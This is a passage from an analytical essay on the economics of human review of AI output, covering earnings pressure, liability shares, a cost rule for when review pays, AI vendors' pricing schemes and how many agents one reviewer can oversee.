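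A company with enough cash can ignore the pressure to recover capital costs for a while. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and has spent little of the $141 billion it has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Investors don't always want less safety, either. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, a Morningstar analyst advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. The analyst also warned that poor safety could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. An investor who takes both points seriously might pay for some safeguards and object to others.

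### Earnings targets and managers' pay

Accounting rules spread sunk capital costs over later years as depreciation, which lowers each year's reported profit. Managers can't reduce that charge without changing the accounts, so those who need to reach a profit target have to raise revenue or cut other costs.

Missing an earnings target can be expensive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed analysts' forecast for late 2004 by one cent a share. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a further reason to make cuts, especially if the harm from them will appear only later.

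Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for this pressure in American injury records. They compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. A company that barely reaches its target is more likely to have strained to get there. Their sample covers 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

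About one in 24 workers was injured at companies that barely met the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, the gap was 5–15%. Injury rates were higher where the companies that barely met the forecast had cut optional spending or raised output per employee. The gap was smaller in unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts.

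Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure directly. Some companies that missed their forecasts had presumably strained just as hard to meet them, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. But companies that barely reach their targets may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

Airlines show a similar pattern. The BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal, and 7% less likely for each 10% that profits departed from the goal in either direction. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that higher profits are associated with greater safety, unless the pressure comes partly from being close to a target.

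Stock-market pressure may also encourage rare but serious risks. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. Under listed owners, output per hour rose by 13%, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose by about four times the sample average. The most obviously dangerous violations did not increase. These changes all came in years of falling coal prices, when managers had most to fear from shareholders who could not tell bad luck from bad management. Similarly, cutting the job of someone who checks an AI system's work and seldom finds a mistake may look like an easy saving until a serious mistake gets through.

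Analysts can also protect safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and were more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay contract. The earnings channel therefore depends on what the targets measure. It is also weak in companies whose controlling owners tolerate poor quarterly earnings.

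### Products chosen before the money is spent

A cost is sunk only after someone has paid it, so before then it can still affect whether a company invests. Suppose a proposed data centre would have a capital charge of $264 million a year. Before that charge, selling supervised assistants would earn $200 million a year, and selling full replacement would earn $300 million. A company would build the data centre if it expected to sell full replacement, but not if it expected to sell assistants. Large data centres will then tend to belong to companies that already planned to replace workers, even if the sunk cost did not change any company's plans.

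Caballero's model suggests why the largest plans might depend on replacing labour. Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI can do some of the workers' tasks, so adding more AI also adds labour, and the return on each addition stays level for longer. The return falls once AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of data or of organisations able to use it. The time people have to check AI's work could be another limit, in which case a company planning a very large data centre would want AI that needs less checking.

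But a company that plans to sell AI that fully replaces workers can still switch to another product. If customers turn out to want assistants, the company in the example will sell them, since $200 million is better than nothing and the same chips can run either product. The plan has a lasting effect only if switching is expensive, for instance because the company has promised customers savings that depend on dismissing staff.

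### Owners with much to lose

An expensive asset can also make its owner more careful. Suppose dropping human checks saves a company $20 million a year but adds a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would end the business. If the company's future profits are worth $2 billion, the expected loss is $40 million a year, so it should keep the checks. If they are worth only $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so it gains by dropping them.

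An owner's reason for caution depends on how much the asset will earn, which may be far less than it cost. A company with large debts and poor prospects has little to protect, so a data centre that might make a prosperous owner cautious can make such a company reckless. Nuclear reactors give their owners a particularly strong reason for caution, because they earn nothing while a regulator keeps them shut. AI chips give a weaker reason, because if a scandal ruins a company's claims service, the company can still rent the chips to someone else.

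Coal mine owners became more careful when accidents looked more expensive. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18–80% and productivity fell by 11%. It also found some evidence that these mines employed more managers.

Owners are careful only about losses they expect to bear themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that one more workplace injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, partly because workers want higher wages for dangerous jobs. They call this figure very rough. Stamolampros points out that an airline, by contrast, bears far less than the full loss an accident causes society.

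### From injuries to AI reviewers

These studies all measure injuries, accidents or violations, not the removal of people who check AI. At most, they treat supervision as one kind of safety spending, alongside training and maintenance. An injury rate can rise because a company dismissed its supervisors, but also because it put off repairs or made people work longer hours.

The typical effects are also modest. A 5–15% rise in injury rates suggests that a company has become less careful, which is a smaller change than replacing the human reviewer entirely. The studies support the claim that financial pressure can weaken safety, but they cannot show how often it would lead a company to stop checking an AI's work.

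The effect could be stronger with AI. An injured employee can claim compensation, and colleagues may leave or ask for more pay. But if an AI wrongly refuses a customer's insurance claim and the customer never challenges it, the insurer saves money. Caskey and Ozel found that the effect is weaker where injuries cost employers more, which suggests that pressure does the most damage when someone else pays for the mistake.

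Other differences suggest a weaker effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are far larger and richer than most companies in these samples, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. In these studies, the company under financial pressure also ran the mine, factory or airline. The studies are therefore a better guide to how a developer under pressure might treat its own safety staff than to what an insurer will do, since the insurer does not owe the developer's debts.

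## When a buyer pays for a reviewer

An insurer gains from having a person check the AI's work only if the check saves more than the reviewer costs. The AI's price has little effect on whether it does.

### Work as a set of tasks

Economists usually study automation one task at a time. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Making a shirt, for example, involves spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting and marketing. A claims handler's job likewise includes reading the policy, looking for fraud and deciding what to pay, and a machine can take over some of these tasks without taking over the whole job.

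Automation lowers the demand for labour when machines take over workers' tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production leads firms to produce more and so need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. New kinds of task create further demand for workers. In the United States, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, rather than by counting tasks.

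The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. If it is only slightly cheaper, the worker still loses the task but the firm gains little, so there is hardly any extra production to create work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human staff even though most people think it is poor.

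In this model, a worker or a machine does each task, and nobody checks the result. To see when a firm would pay for a reviewer, we have to add the cost of checking and the cost of mistakes to the model.

### The review rule

Suppose AI costs *c* per case, including a share of the cost of setting it up. It makes an error with probability *p*, and each error does damage *L*. The deployer bears a share *b* of the damage (the borne share of harm). A reviewer costs *R* per case and catches a share *d* of the errors (the detection rate).

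Without a reviewer, the average case costs the deployer

*c* + *bpL*

With a reviewer, it costs

*c* + *R* + *b*(1 − *d*)*pL*

Review pays if the cost with a reviewer is lower, which is true when

*R* < *bdpL*

The right-hand side is the loss the reviewer prevents for the deployer. The price of the AI, *c*, cancels out because the deployer pays it with or without a reviewer. A price cut therefore doesn't change the deployer's incentive to check each case.

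In an invented example, review costs $15 a case, the AI makes an error in 10% of cases, each error does $300 of damage, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Errors do $30 of damage per case on average, and the reviewer prevents $24 of it. The review is therefore worth its $15 if we count everyone's losses. But the deployer gains from it only if it bears more than 62.5% of the damage, since 15 is 62.5% of 24. An insurer that deploys the AI and bears half the damage would spend $15 to save itself $12, so it does better without the reviewer. Laws that make deployers pay for more of the harm can change this decision.

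Better AI also weakens the case for review. If the AI makes an error in only 5% of cases, the reviewer prevents just $12 of damage per case, so paying $15 for the review isn't worthwhile even for a deployer that bears all the damage. Dropping the reviewer then lowers the total cost, but the damage that gets through rises to $15 per case, from $6 with the old AI and a reviewer. Dropping the reviewer is the right choice only if $300 is the right figure for the damage per error. A firm that underestimates *L*, as it easily might with rare and serious errors, will drop the reviewer too early. It may also overestimate *d*, since reviewers who seldom find a mistake can become less attentive.

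### Where expensive AI favours full replacement

The price of the AI does affect whether the insurer uses AI at all. Suppose an employee can settle a case for $60. For an insurer that bears half the damage, AI with a reviewer costs *c* + $18 and AI without one costs *c* + $15:

| Price of the AI | Employee alone | AI with a reviewer | AI without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | $38 | $35 |
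| $43 | $60 | $61 | $58 |
| $50 | $60 | $68 | $65 |

When the AI costs $20, the insurer saves most by leaving out the reviewer, but it would still save money if a regulator required one. At $50, it keeps the employee. Between $42 and $45, AI is cheaper than the employee only without a reviewer. A developer that has to charge $43 to cover its capital charge can therefore sell this insurer a full replacement for the employee, but not a supervised assistant.

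High hardware costs could therefore favour full replacement even without pressure from impatient lenders or shareholders. But this applies only within a $3 range of prices, equal to what the insurer saves by dropping the reviewer, and the range disappears if the insurer bears more than 62.5% of the damage. Even if the insurer bore none of it, the range would be $15 wide, from $45 to $60. A developer that cuts its prices to fill idle chips may also charge less than this range, and customers could then afford AI with a reviewer.

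Sales within the range do little good. At $43, the insurer saves $2 on a $60 task, which makes the AI a so-so technology. If we include the damage to other people, unreviewed AI costs $73 a case and reviewed AI costs $64, both more than the employee.

These figures leave out the employee's own mistakes, the cost of correcting the AI's errors, and any good work the reviewer rejects. If the employee got 5% of cases wrong, the range would rise to $49.50–52.50, but the rule for when review pays would stay the same. The cost of corrections matters more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much of a task to hand to an AI and has to redo the task after finding an error. If redoing a case costs $60, review pays only for a deployer that bears more than 82.5% of the damage, and the range in which only unreviewed AI sells widens to $37.20–45. The worker in the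 model also chooses how carefully to check the AI's work, so a firm could pay for review and get very little of it.

### Checking some of the work

The insurer can also choose to review only some cases. Suppose its software can flag a fifth of cases as risky, and the error rate is 30% among those and 5% among the rest. The average error rate is still 10%. Review now saves the insurer $36 on a risky case and $6 on an ordinary one, so paying $15 for a review is worthwhile only for the risky cases. The reviewer checks a fifth of the work and catches almost half of the errors.

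This costs the insurer *c* + $10.80 per case, less than reviewing everything or nothing. The insurer could pay up to $49.20 for the AI and still save money compared with the employee. A developer that charges $43 can therefore sell to this insurer without the insurer giving up review entirely. Allianz's system for pet claims in Germany similarly passes uncertain cases to staff.

It is hard to know which answers are safe to release without human review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a method for AI systems that automatically check their own answers. Before the system goes into use, experts grade some of its answers, and their grades determine how high an answer must score on the automatic check to be released without human review. In a test on financial questions, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24% as the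 experts graded more answers, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A firm must therefore pay for a lot of human checking before it can safely do less, and even then about three quarters of the answers in this test still needed human review.

Firms can also reduce review by having AI do a chain of tasks and checking only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who finds data, analyses it and writes a report. If AI writes only the report, a person has to check the report. If AI does all three steps, the person still checks only the report, and in the paper's model this takes no more effort. It can make sense for a firm to give AI a step that a person would do better, because giving that step to a person would break the chain and require another check.

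Errors can build up from one step to the next. If AI does each of three steps correctly 95% of the time, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. A reviewer who sees a well-written report may also have trouble noticing that the data behind it was wrong.

Demirer and colleagues compared records of how people use AI with lists of the steps in many kinds of work. AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the steps next to it. This fits their model, although neighbouring steps may suit AI for the same reasons. The model implies that improvements in AI may have little effect for a while and then suddenly make much longer chains of AI steps worthwhile. Human oversight could therefore decrease greatly even if no firm dismisses a reviewer.

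### Cheap AI and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues, who expect firms to use more and more unverified AI, base their argument on two costs. In their model, the cost to automate a task is

difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

The cost to verify the result is

expert's wage × time until an error shows / expert's experience

A firm automates a task if AI costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The firm verifies the result if a check costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for one. In the review rule, this budget is *bdpL*, or $12 for the insurer that bears half the damage.

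A programmer's tools can report a coding mistake in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole time until an error shows as a cost, even if the check takes an hour, because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it. This makes long-term decisions look extremely expensive to verify, but a firm that pays only for the reviewer's hour would face a much smaller bill.

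Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work unchecked (the "runaway risk zone") |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do work that others can check | People do work that is hard to check |

The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share that AI can do more cheaply, until it reaches 100%. Suppose AI is cheaper for 40% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, so the gap is minus 10 percentage points. If computing power doubles and nothing else changes, AI is cheaper for 80% of tasks and the gap rises to 30 points. At least 30% of all tasks are then cheaper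 to automate but too expensive to verify.

Some tasks can be unsafe even when the gap is negative, because the tasks people can verify may not be the ones AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger lies in the tasks that fall into the runaway risk zone.

A firm can have good reasons to use AI in that zone because it keeps the whole saving from automation but bears only part of the damage, as in the review rule. In the model, the firm spends more on verification when it is liable for more of the harm, and as little as it can when it is liable for none. It also spends more as it uses more agents, because more of its money is at risk. Cheap AI could therefore lead a firm with real liability to spend more on checking in total. Firms as a group would still check too little, because each one's work produces tools and knowledge that others can use for free.

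Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become harder as AI takes over routine work, because people gain the experience they need to verify by doing that work. In their simplified model, if AI takes over half of it and no other training replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. They cite Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That suggests firms are training fewer beginners, but it does not show that the remaining reviewers have become worse. Reviewers may also hasten their own replacement, since developers can use their corrections to train better AI.

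More computing power also makes it cheaper to check AI with other AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems may miss the same errors, so a firm could think it was safe while its risks grew. They assume this problem is large but do not measure it, and they do not estimate what verification costs in any real industry or how much firms will pay for it. Their prediction of a growing gap depends on computing power increasing faster than people can find cheaper ways to check AI output. Checking is already easy in some fields. The paper gives the example of mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how the AI found them.

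Computing power is in the denominator of the cost to automate, so more hardware makes AI cheaper. This widens the gap whether or not the hardware ever earns back its cost. The firms in the model pay for computing, but for a given number of agents, this expense doesn't affect how much they spend on verification, just as *c* has no effect in the review rule.

### Work that stays with people

Other economists expect human judgement to become more valuable as AI improves. Catalini and colleagues describe models by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in which AI is a "bicycle for the mind". It does the work, but a person has to see what is worth doing and recognise a good result. A machine relies on judgements that someone specified in advance, so it can't adapt to the situation as a person can. The resulting loss is called the flexibility gap. If the gap lasts, better AI makes adaptable people more valuable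 and full automation less likely.

Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will acquire this kind of judgement by learning from experience and simulating the results of their actions. They add that someone who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. The two sides disagree mainly about what future AI will be able to do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that humans will keep their advantage, while Catalini and colleagues assume that it will shrink, so neither model can show which assumption is right.

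Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make a different argument in *O-Ring Automation*, based on how tasks depend on each other. In their model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the product. Suppose a product worth $1,000 needs ten tasks, and people do nine of them at 90% quality. Improving the tenth task from 80% to 90% adds about $39 to the product's expected value. If machines do the other nine at 99% quality, the same improvement adds about $91. A worker with fewer tasks can also spend more time on each. For both reasons, workers' income can rise when machines take over part of their work, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of jobs' exposure to AI overstate the likely displacement.

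This argument favours people who do a task themselves more than people who check the AI's work. When the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the remaining human task becomes more valuable, but a reviewer has only a tenth as many errors to catch. Review keeps its value only if each error becomes more damaging, for example because it spoils a more valuable product. A firm could therefore depend heavily on its skilled staff and still have nobody reading what the AI produces.

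### Assistants and idle computers

Some economic theory does connect full replacement with how much hardware can earn. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which people with less knowledge do routine work and take the problems they cannot solve to people with more. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do routine work or give advice, while assistants can only give advice.

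Total output is higher with autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable people gain more from it, because they can use AI for routine work and concentrate on hard problems. The least knowledgeable do better with assistants, which help them without competing for their jobs.

The two kinds of AI also earn different amounts for the owners of the hardware. People have limited time to use an assistant. If there is more computing power than they can use, some of it sits idle, and competition drives the rental price of all of it to zero. Autonomous AI can use the spare computing power, and each unit then earns as much as a person with the same knowledge. In this model, the owners of data centres can recover their costs only if AI works autonomously.

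This result supports the claim that the need for revenue pushes companies towards full replacement, but only if computing power is abundant. Microsoft and other cloud companies now have more customers than they can serve, so they can charge for assistants too. The result would matter more if they built too many data centres.

In this model, knowledgeable people also still handle the problems that autonomous AI cannot solve, so autonomous does not mean unsupervised. A failed task produces nothing and does no damage, and the people involved know it failed, so the model leaves out the errors that reviewers are there to find. It shows why hardware owners might want AI that can work without a person, but not why a buyer would stop checking the results.

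### When AI costs more than staff

The narrow range in which only unreviewed AI sells matters only if AI costs nearly as much as the workers it could replace. In 2026, some companies reported that it costs even more. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. Uber ranked staff on leaderboards to encourage them to use AI coding tools, and by April it had used up its 2026 budget for those tools, according to Rogelberg's *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* (2026).

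These reports give total bills rather than the cost of each task, so they don't show that AI costs more than a person doing the same work. Catanzaro's team does AI research, which depends on computing, and Uber's bill grew because its staff used the tools so much.

Rogelberg also quotes Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance, who said that high costs were leading some firms to treat AI as an aid to workers rather than a substitute. Lee thinks AI will have to become more reliable and need less oversight before it makes economic sense to replace workers with it. The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% in four years. If prices fall with costs, AI will become much cheaper than staff for most tasks, and customers who want a reviewer will be able to afford one.

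Review can be a large part of the cost of using AI. LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity* cites the economist Anders Humlum's finding that people spend about half of their time with language models managing them, including checking quality and rewriting instructions. In TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?*, an executive at the company Pearl says that support, corrections and oversight can wipe out the expected savings in complex or risky work.

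The same article describes two companies that responded to these costs differently. A drinks distributor considered using AI to cut the time to register a new customer from two weeks to less than half a day. The project would have cost about as much as three years of the existing team's labour, so the distributor kept the team instead. Litera, which makes software for lawyers, uses AI to write nearly 70% of its code, but an engineer still reviews every line. Litera can be liable to its customers for a mistake in its products, so *b* and *L* are both high and review is worth paying for.

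Earlier evidence also suggests that expensive AI mostly protects workers. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which visual tasks, such as inspecting products, were worth automating. AI was cheaper than people for tasks that accounted for only about 23% of the wages paid for such work, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*. Rogelberg cites the study in support of the 2026 reports, but it covered computer vision and came before today's AI agents. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the researchers predicted that automation would slow once firms had automated the tasks that were already worthwhile. Automating the rest would require much cheaper AI or new ways of selling it.

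Neil Thompson, who led the vision study, said in a podcast that LaMontagne summarises that the last improvements in accuracy are extremely expensive. A buyer can avoid paying for them by using a reviewer. In the example above, a reviewed AI with a 10% error rate lets through as many errors as an unreviewed AI with a 2% error rate. An insurer that bears all the damage would pay up to $15 a case more for the better AI, because it could save the reviewer's cost without letting more errors through. An insurer that bears none of the damage has no financial reason to pay for the reviewer or the better AI.

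## How sellers are paid and how fully their hardware is used

An AI company cannot make an insurer dismiss its reviewers, but it decides what to charge for. Depending on that choice, it may earn more, less or the same when a person handles a case. AI companies mostly charge per user, per unit of work the AI does, or per result.

### Charging per user or per action

Salesforce makes software for sales and customer service and sells AI agents in several of these ways. *Agentforce Pricing* offers a customer's employees unlimited use of the agents for $125 per user a month. If the customer replaces ten of those employees with AI, Salesforce loses ten licences. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes this as a trap for older software companies, whose customers need fewer licences as the AI gets better. Sierra, a start-up whose agents answer customers' questions, competes with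 those companies and so has an interest in making this claim, but its arithmetic is right. A company that charges per user therefore has a reason to sell assistants that employees supervise.

But the seller earns the same $125 from an employee who approves every answer without reading it as from one who reads them all, so it has no reason to care how well users supervise.

Developers such as Anthropic usually charge businesses for the amount of text their models read and write, which roughly follows the computing used. Salesforce's nearest equivalent is a charge of 10 cents for each action an agent takes, such as looking up an order. In the company's examples, an agent takes two actions to tell a customer where an order is and three to help an employee with a customer's case. An action costs the same whether or not an employee is involved. The bill rises when the agent does more, so the seller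 earns more from long tasks and from repeated attempts at the same task. A person who stops an agent early because it has misunderstood the job lowers the seller's income.

### Charging per result

Sierra earns money only when its agent completes a task, such as answering a question or persuading a customer not to cancel a membership. In most cases it charges nothing if a person has to take over. Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom, costs 99 cents for each conversation it resolves (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). Salesforce, which has agreed to buy Fin, charges $2 per resolution for one of its own agents. That price became generally available in July 2026, according to Communicate Online's *Salesforce launches Agentforce Help Agent with pay-per-resolution pricing*. Charging by result may still be the exception. When Salesforce introduced its charge per action in May 2025, an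 analyst it quoted said that most businesses still preferred licences, although interest in paying for outcomes was growing (Salesforce, 2025).

The seller needs a rule for what counts as resolved, and that rule depends mainly on the customer's behaviour. With Fin, a conversation counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom charges even if the customer left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. According to Intercom, a phone call counts as resolved if it ends for any reason after Fin has given one answer.

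Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives Salesforce's definition. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either never have gone to a person or have given explicitly positive last feedback. Salesforce can therefore charge for a case that a person finished, if the customer was pleased with the AI. Two hours of silence in messaging, or ten minutes on the phone, counts as success.

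Zendesk, another maker of customer-service software, has a stricter rule and charges only for "verified" resolutions. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a "contained" resolution as one the AI handled without a person, and a verified one as one where further signs confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Since May 2026, however, the success rate Zendesk reports to customers has included both kinds. If 1,000 conversations include 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in the service or the bill, and a manager deciding how many staff to keep would see the higher rate.

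None of these rules deals well with a mistake the customer cannot recognise. Suppose Laura, the householder with the spoiled food, asks an AI agent whether her policy covers it. The agent wrongly tells her that it doesn't, and she thanks it and leaves. Under Intercom's terms, that is a confirmed resolution. An employee who knew the policy could have caught the error, but Laura could not, because she did not know what her policy covered.

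### A thousand conversations

Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations with customers each month. An employee costs $5,000 a month and can answer 500 of them, so each conversation costs $10 in labor. An employee who only checks the AI's drafts can handle all 1,000. The AI takes three actions in every conversation, even if it then hands the case to a person.

| The seller charges | An employee checks and sends every answer | AI settles 600, an employee takes over 400 | AI settles all 1,000 |
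|---|---|---|---|
| $125 per user | $125 | $125 | $0 |
| $0.10 per action | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $0.99 per result | $0 | $594 | $990 |
| $2 per result | $0 | $1,200 | $2,000 |

A seller that charges by result gains 99 cents or $2 from every hand-off it avoids. The cost of the hardware doesn't affect this gain, because the AI has already attempted the case before handing it over. The seller can avoid hand-offs by improving the AI or by making a person harder to reach. It doesn't fully control this, since buyers set some of the rules for when Fin passes a conversation to their staff.

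Free hand-offs have the opposite effect on the buyer, who has less reason to avoid them. Salesforce also sells agents at $2 per conversation, whatever the outcome. A conversation then costs the buyer $2 if the AI settles it and $12 if an employee takes over, so avoiding the hand-off saves $10. If the buyer pays the $2 only when the AI settles the conversation, a hand-off costs $10 and avoiding it saves $8. Charging by result therefore moves part of the incentive to avoid hand-offs from the buyer to the seller.

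Sellers can also charge for results that involve a person. Intercom used to charge only for resolutions but now charges for "outcomes", which include hand-offs that the buyer planned. A company might instruct Fin to collect the details of a refund and pass them to an employee for approval, and Intercom would still earn its 99 cents. If 150 of the 400 hand-offs in the example were planned, Fin's bill would rise from $594 to $742.50. Intercom's highest listed price, $9.99, is for finding a promising sales prospect and sending them to the right place, which may be a call with the sales team. Similarly, Sierra suggests charging per conversation for agents that direct callers to the right place.

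Under Fin's terms, the seller still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person or the AI cannot answer the question. These unplanned hand-offs matter most for safety, because they catch problems nobody foresaw when setting up the system.

### Selling to the wage budget

Sellers of AI agents often compare their prices with wages. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's staff say that buyers often know what it costs to have a person resolve a case, and that Fin looks like very good value in comparison. They add that if the price were based on the cost of running the model, the seller would have to discuss its profit margin with every buyer. Salesforce explains its charge per action by comparing a lawyer at $300 an hour with a neighbour's teenager who mows the lawn for $30.

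In the example, a result costs the buyer 99 cents or $2 and replaces $10 of an employee's time, so the seller receives 10–20% of the wage. Replacing all of one employee's work brings in $495 or $1,000 a month, compared with $125 for a licence that helps the employee do it. This supports the claim that a seller can earn more from replacing a worker than from assisting one, but the difference depends on how many cases the worker handles. If the cases were so difficult that an employee could settle only 100 a month, replacing that employee would earn the seller $99 or $200, which is not very different from the $125 licence.

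Developers have made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* described the company as "counting work". The $30tn is an estimate of Anthropic's total addressable market, meaning everything its potential customers might conceivably spend on what it sells. The investor Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic could define this market as the value of all the human labour its systems could theoretically replace, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. Brunicki said one could argue that AI that writes code was already "replacing the work that humans do end-to-end".

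The software market is much smaller. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes an analyst's figure of almost $1.5 trillion a year for business software outside China, a twentieth of the $30 trillion. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 their payments were less than 0.1% of their total expenses. A company that hopes to increase that share greatly will probably need money that its customers now spend on staff.

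The $30 trillion is still weak evidence that Anthropic needs to replace workers. Companies preparing to sell shares have a strong reason to make their markets look as large as possible. Fortune notes that SpaceX recently estimated its market at $28.5 trillion, and that Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019. Brunicki also doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share of the market if customers moved to specialised models based on cheaper open-source systems. The pitch is also about who does the work. Even if an AI does a whole piece of work, a person could still check it at the end, and a buyer can pay for AI out of its wage budget while keeping some of that money for reviewers.

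If AI companies sell work instead of software, customers may also expect them to take responsibility for it. Catalini and colleagues call the new business "software-as-labor" and argue that investors should value such companies by how well they can insure and guarantee their results. The fee rules above give customers much less protection. If a wrong answer costs Laura her whole claim, the seller gives up a dollar or two, and only if she complains.

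### How many agents one person can check

Human review also limits how much AI a customer can use. Suppose an agent works for a time *a* and then waits while a person reviews the result for a time *r*. The whole cycle takes *a* + *r*, and in that time the reviewer can complete (*a* + *r*) / *r* reviews. One person can therefore serve

1 + *a* / *r*

agents. If the agent works for 30 minutes and the review takes 5, the answer is 7.

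This assumes that the agents finish one after another. If both times vary randomly around these averages (following an exponential distribution), several agents sometimes finish together. An agent then waits about eight minutes on average for its review to begin, even though the reviewer is idle nearly a fifth of the time. A firm that wanted shorter waits would have to give each reviewer fewer agents.

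Faster AI tightens the limit. If the agent finishes the same task in 10 minutes and the review still takes 5, one person can serve only 3 agents. Longer tasks loosen it. If each agent works for five hours between five-minute reviews, one person can serve 61. However, five hours of work will usually take longer to check than half an hour's. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to become popular produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person could check in seconds.

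In the example with seven agents, six are working at any moment and one is under review. Each reviewer therefore creates demand for six agents' worth of computing. A seller that wants its customers to use more computing can hope that they hire more reviewers, review faster, or stop reviewing.

### What a pause costs

When an agent waits for a human reviewer, the idle hardware adds very little to the buyer's reasons for dropping the review. Suppose the agent has a chip to itself at $3 an hour, and the reviewer costs $60 an hour. A five-minute review leaves 25 cents' worth of computing unused and takes $5 of the reviewer's time, so dropping it saves the buyer 20 times as much on the reviewer as on the chip.

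The chip usually keeps working while an agent waits for review, because the server handles requests from many users and can work on the others. The system can save a record of the paused agent's work in cheaper storage and load it again after the review, which takes a little extra computing. Large models run on many chips at once, but many users share those chips too. A pause leaves hardware idle only if there are too few other requests to keep it busy.

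A seller with spare capacity is in that position. Suppose it has 1,000 chips, each of which can run one agent, and its customers have 100 reviewers. Each reviewer keeps six chips busy, so 400 are idle. If customers ran agents that nobody reviewed, the seller could rent out those 400 chips for up to $1,200 an hour, at little extra cost beyond electricity. Unattended agents could also work at night and on weekends, whereas a reviewer works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Reviewed agents could do some work at night too, if customers saved the output to check in the morning.

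The seller could keep the same chips busy by helping people review faster. If a review took three minutes instead of five, each reviewer could keep ten agents working, and 100 reviewers would use all 1,000 chips. Better summaries of what the agent did, or software that flags the doubtful parts, might save that much time. But if the seller expanded to 10,000 chips and its customers hired no more reviewers, each review could take only 18 seconds if all the chips were to stay busy. Spare capacity can therefore encourage better oversight tools at first, but it can encourage customers to drop oversight if the hardware grows much faster than the number of reviewers.

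### Weavers and looms

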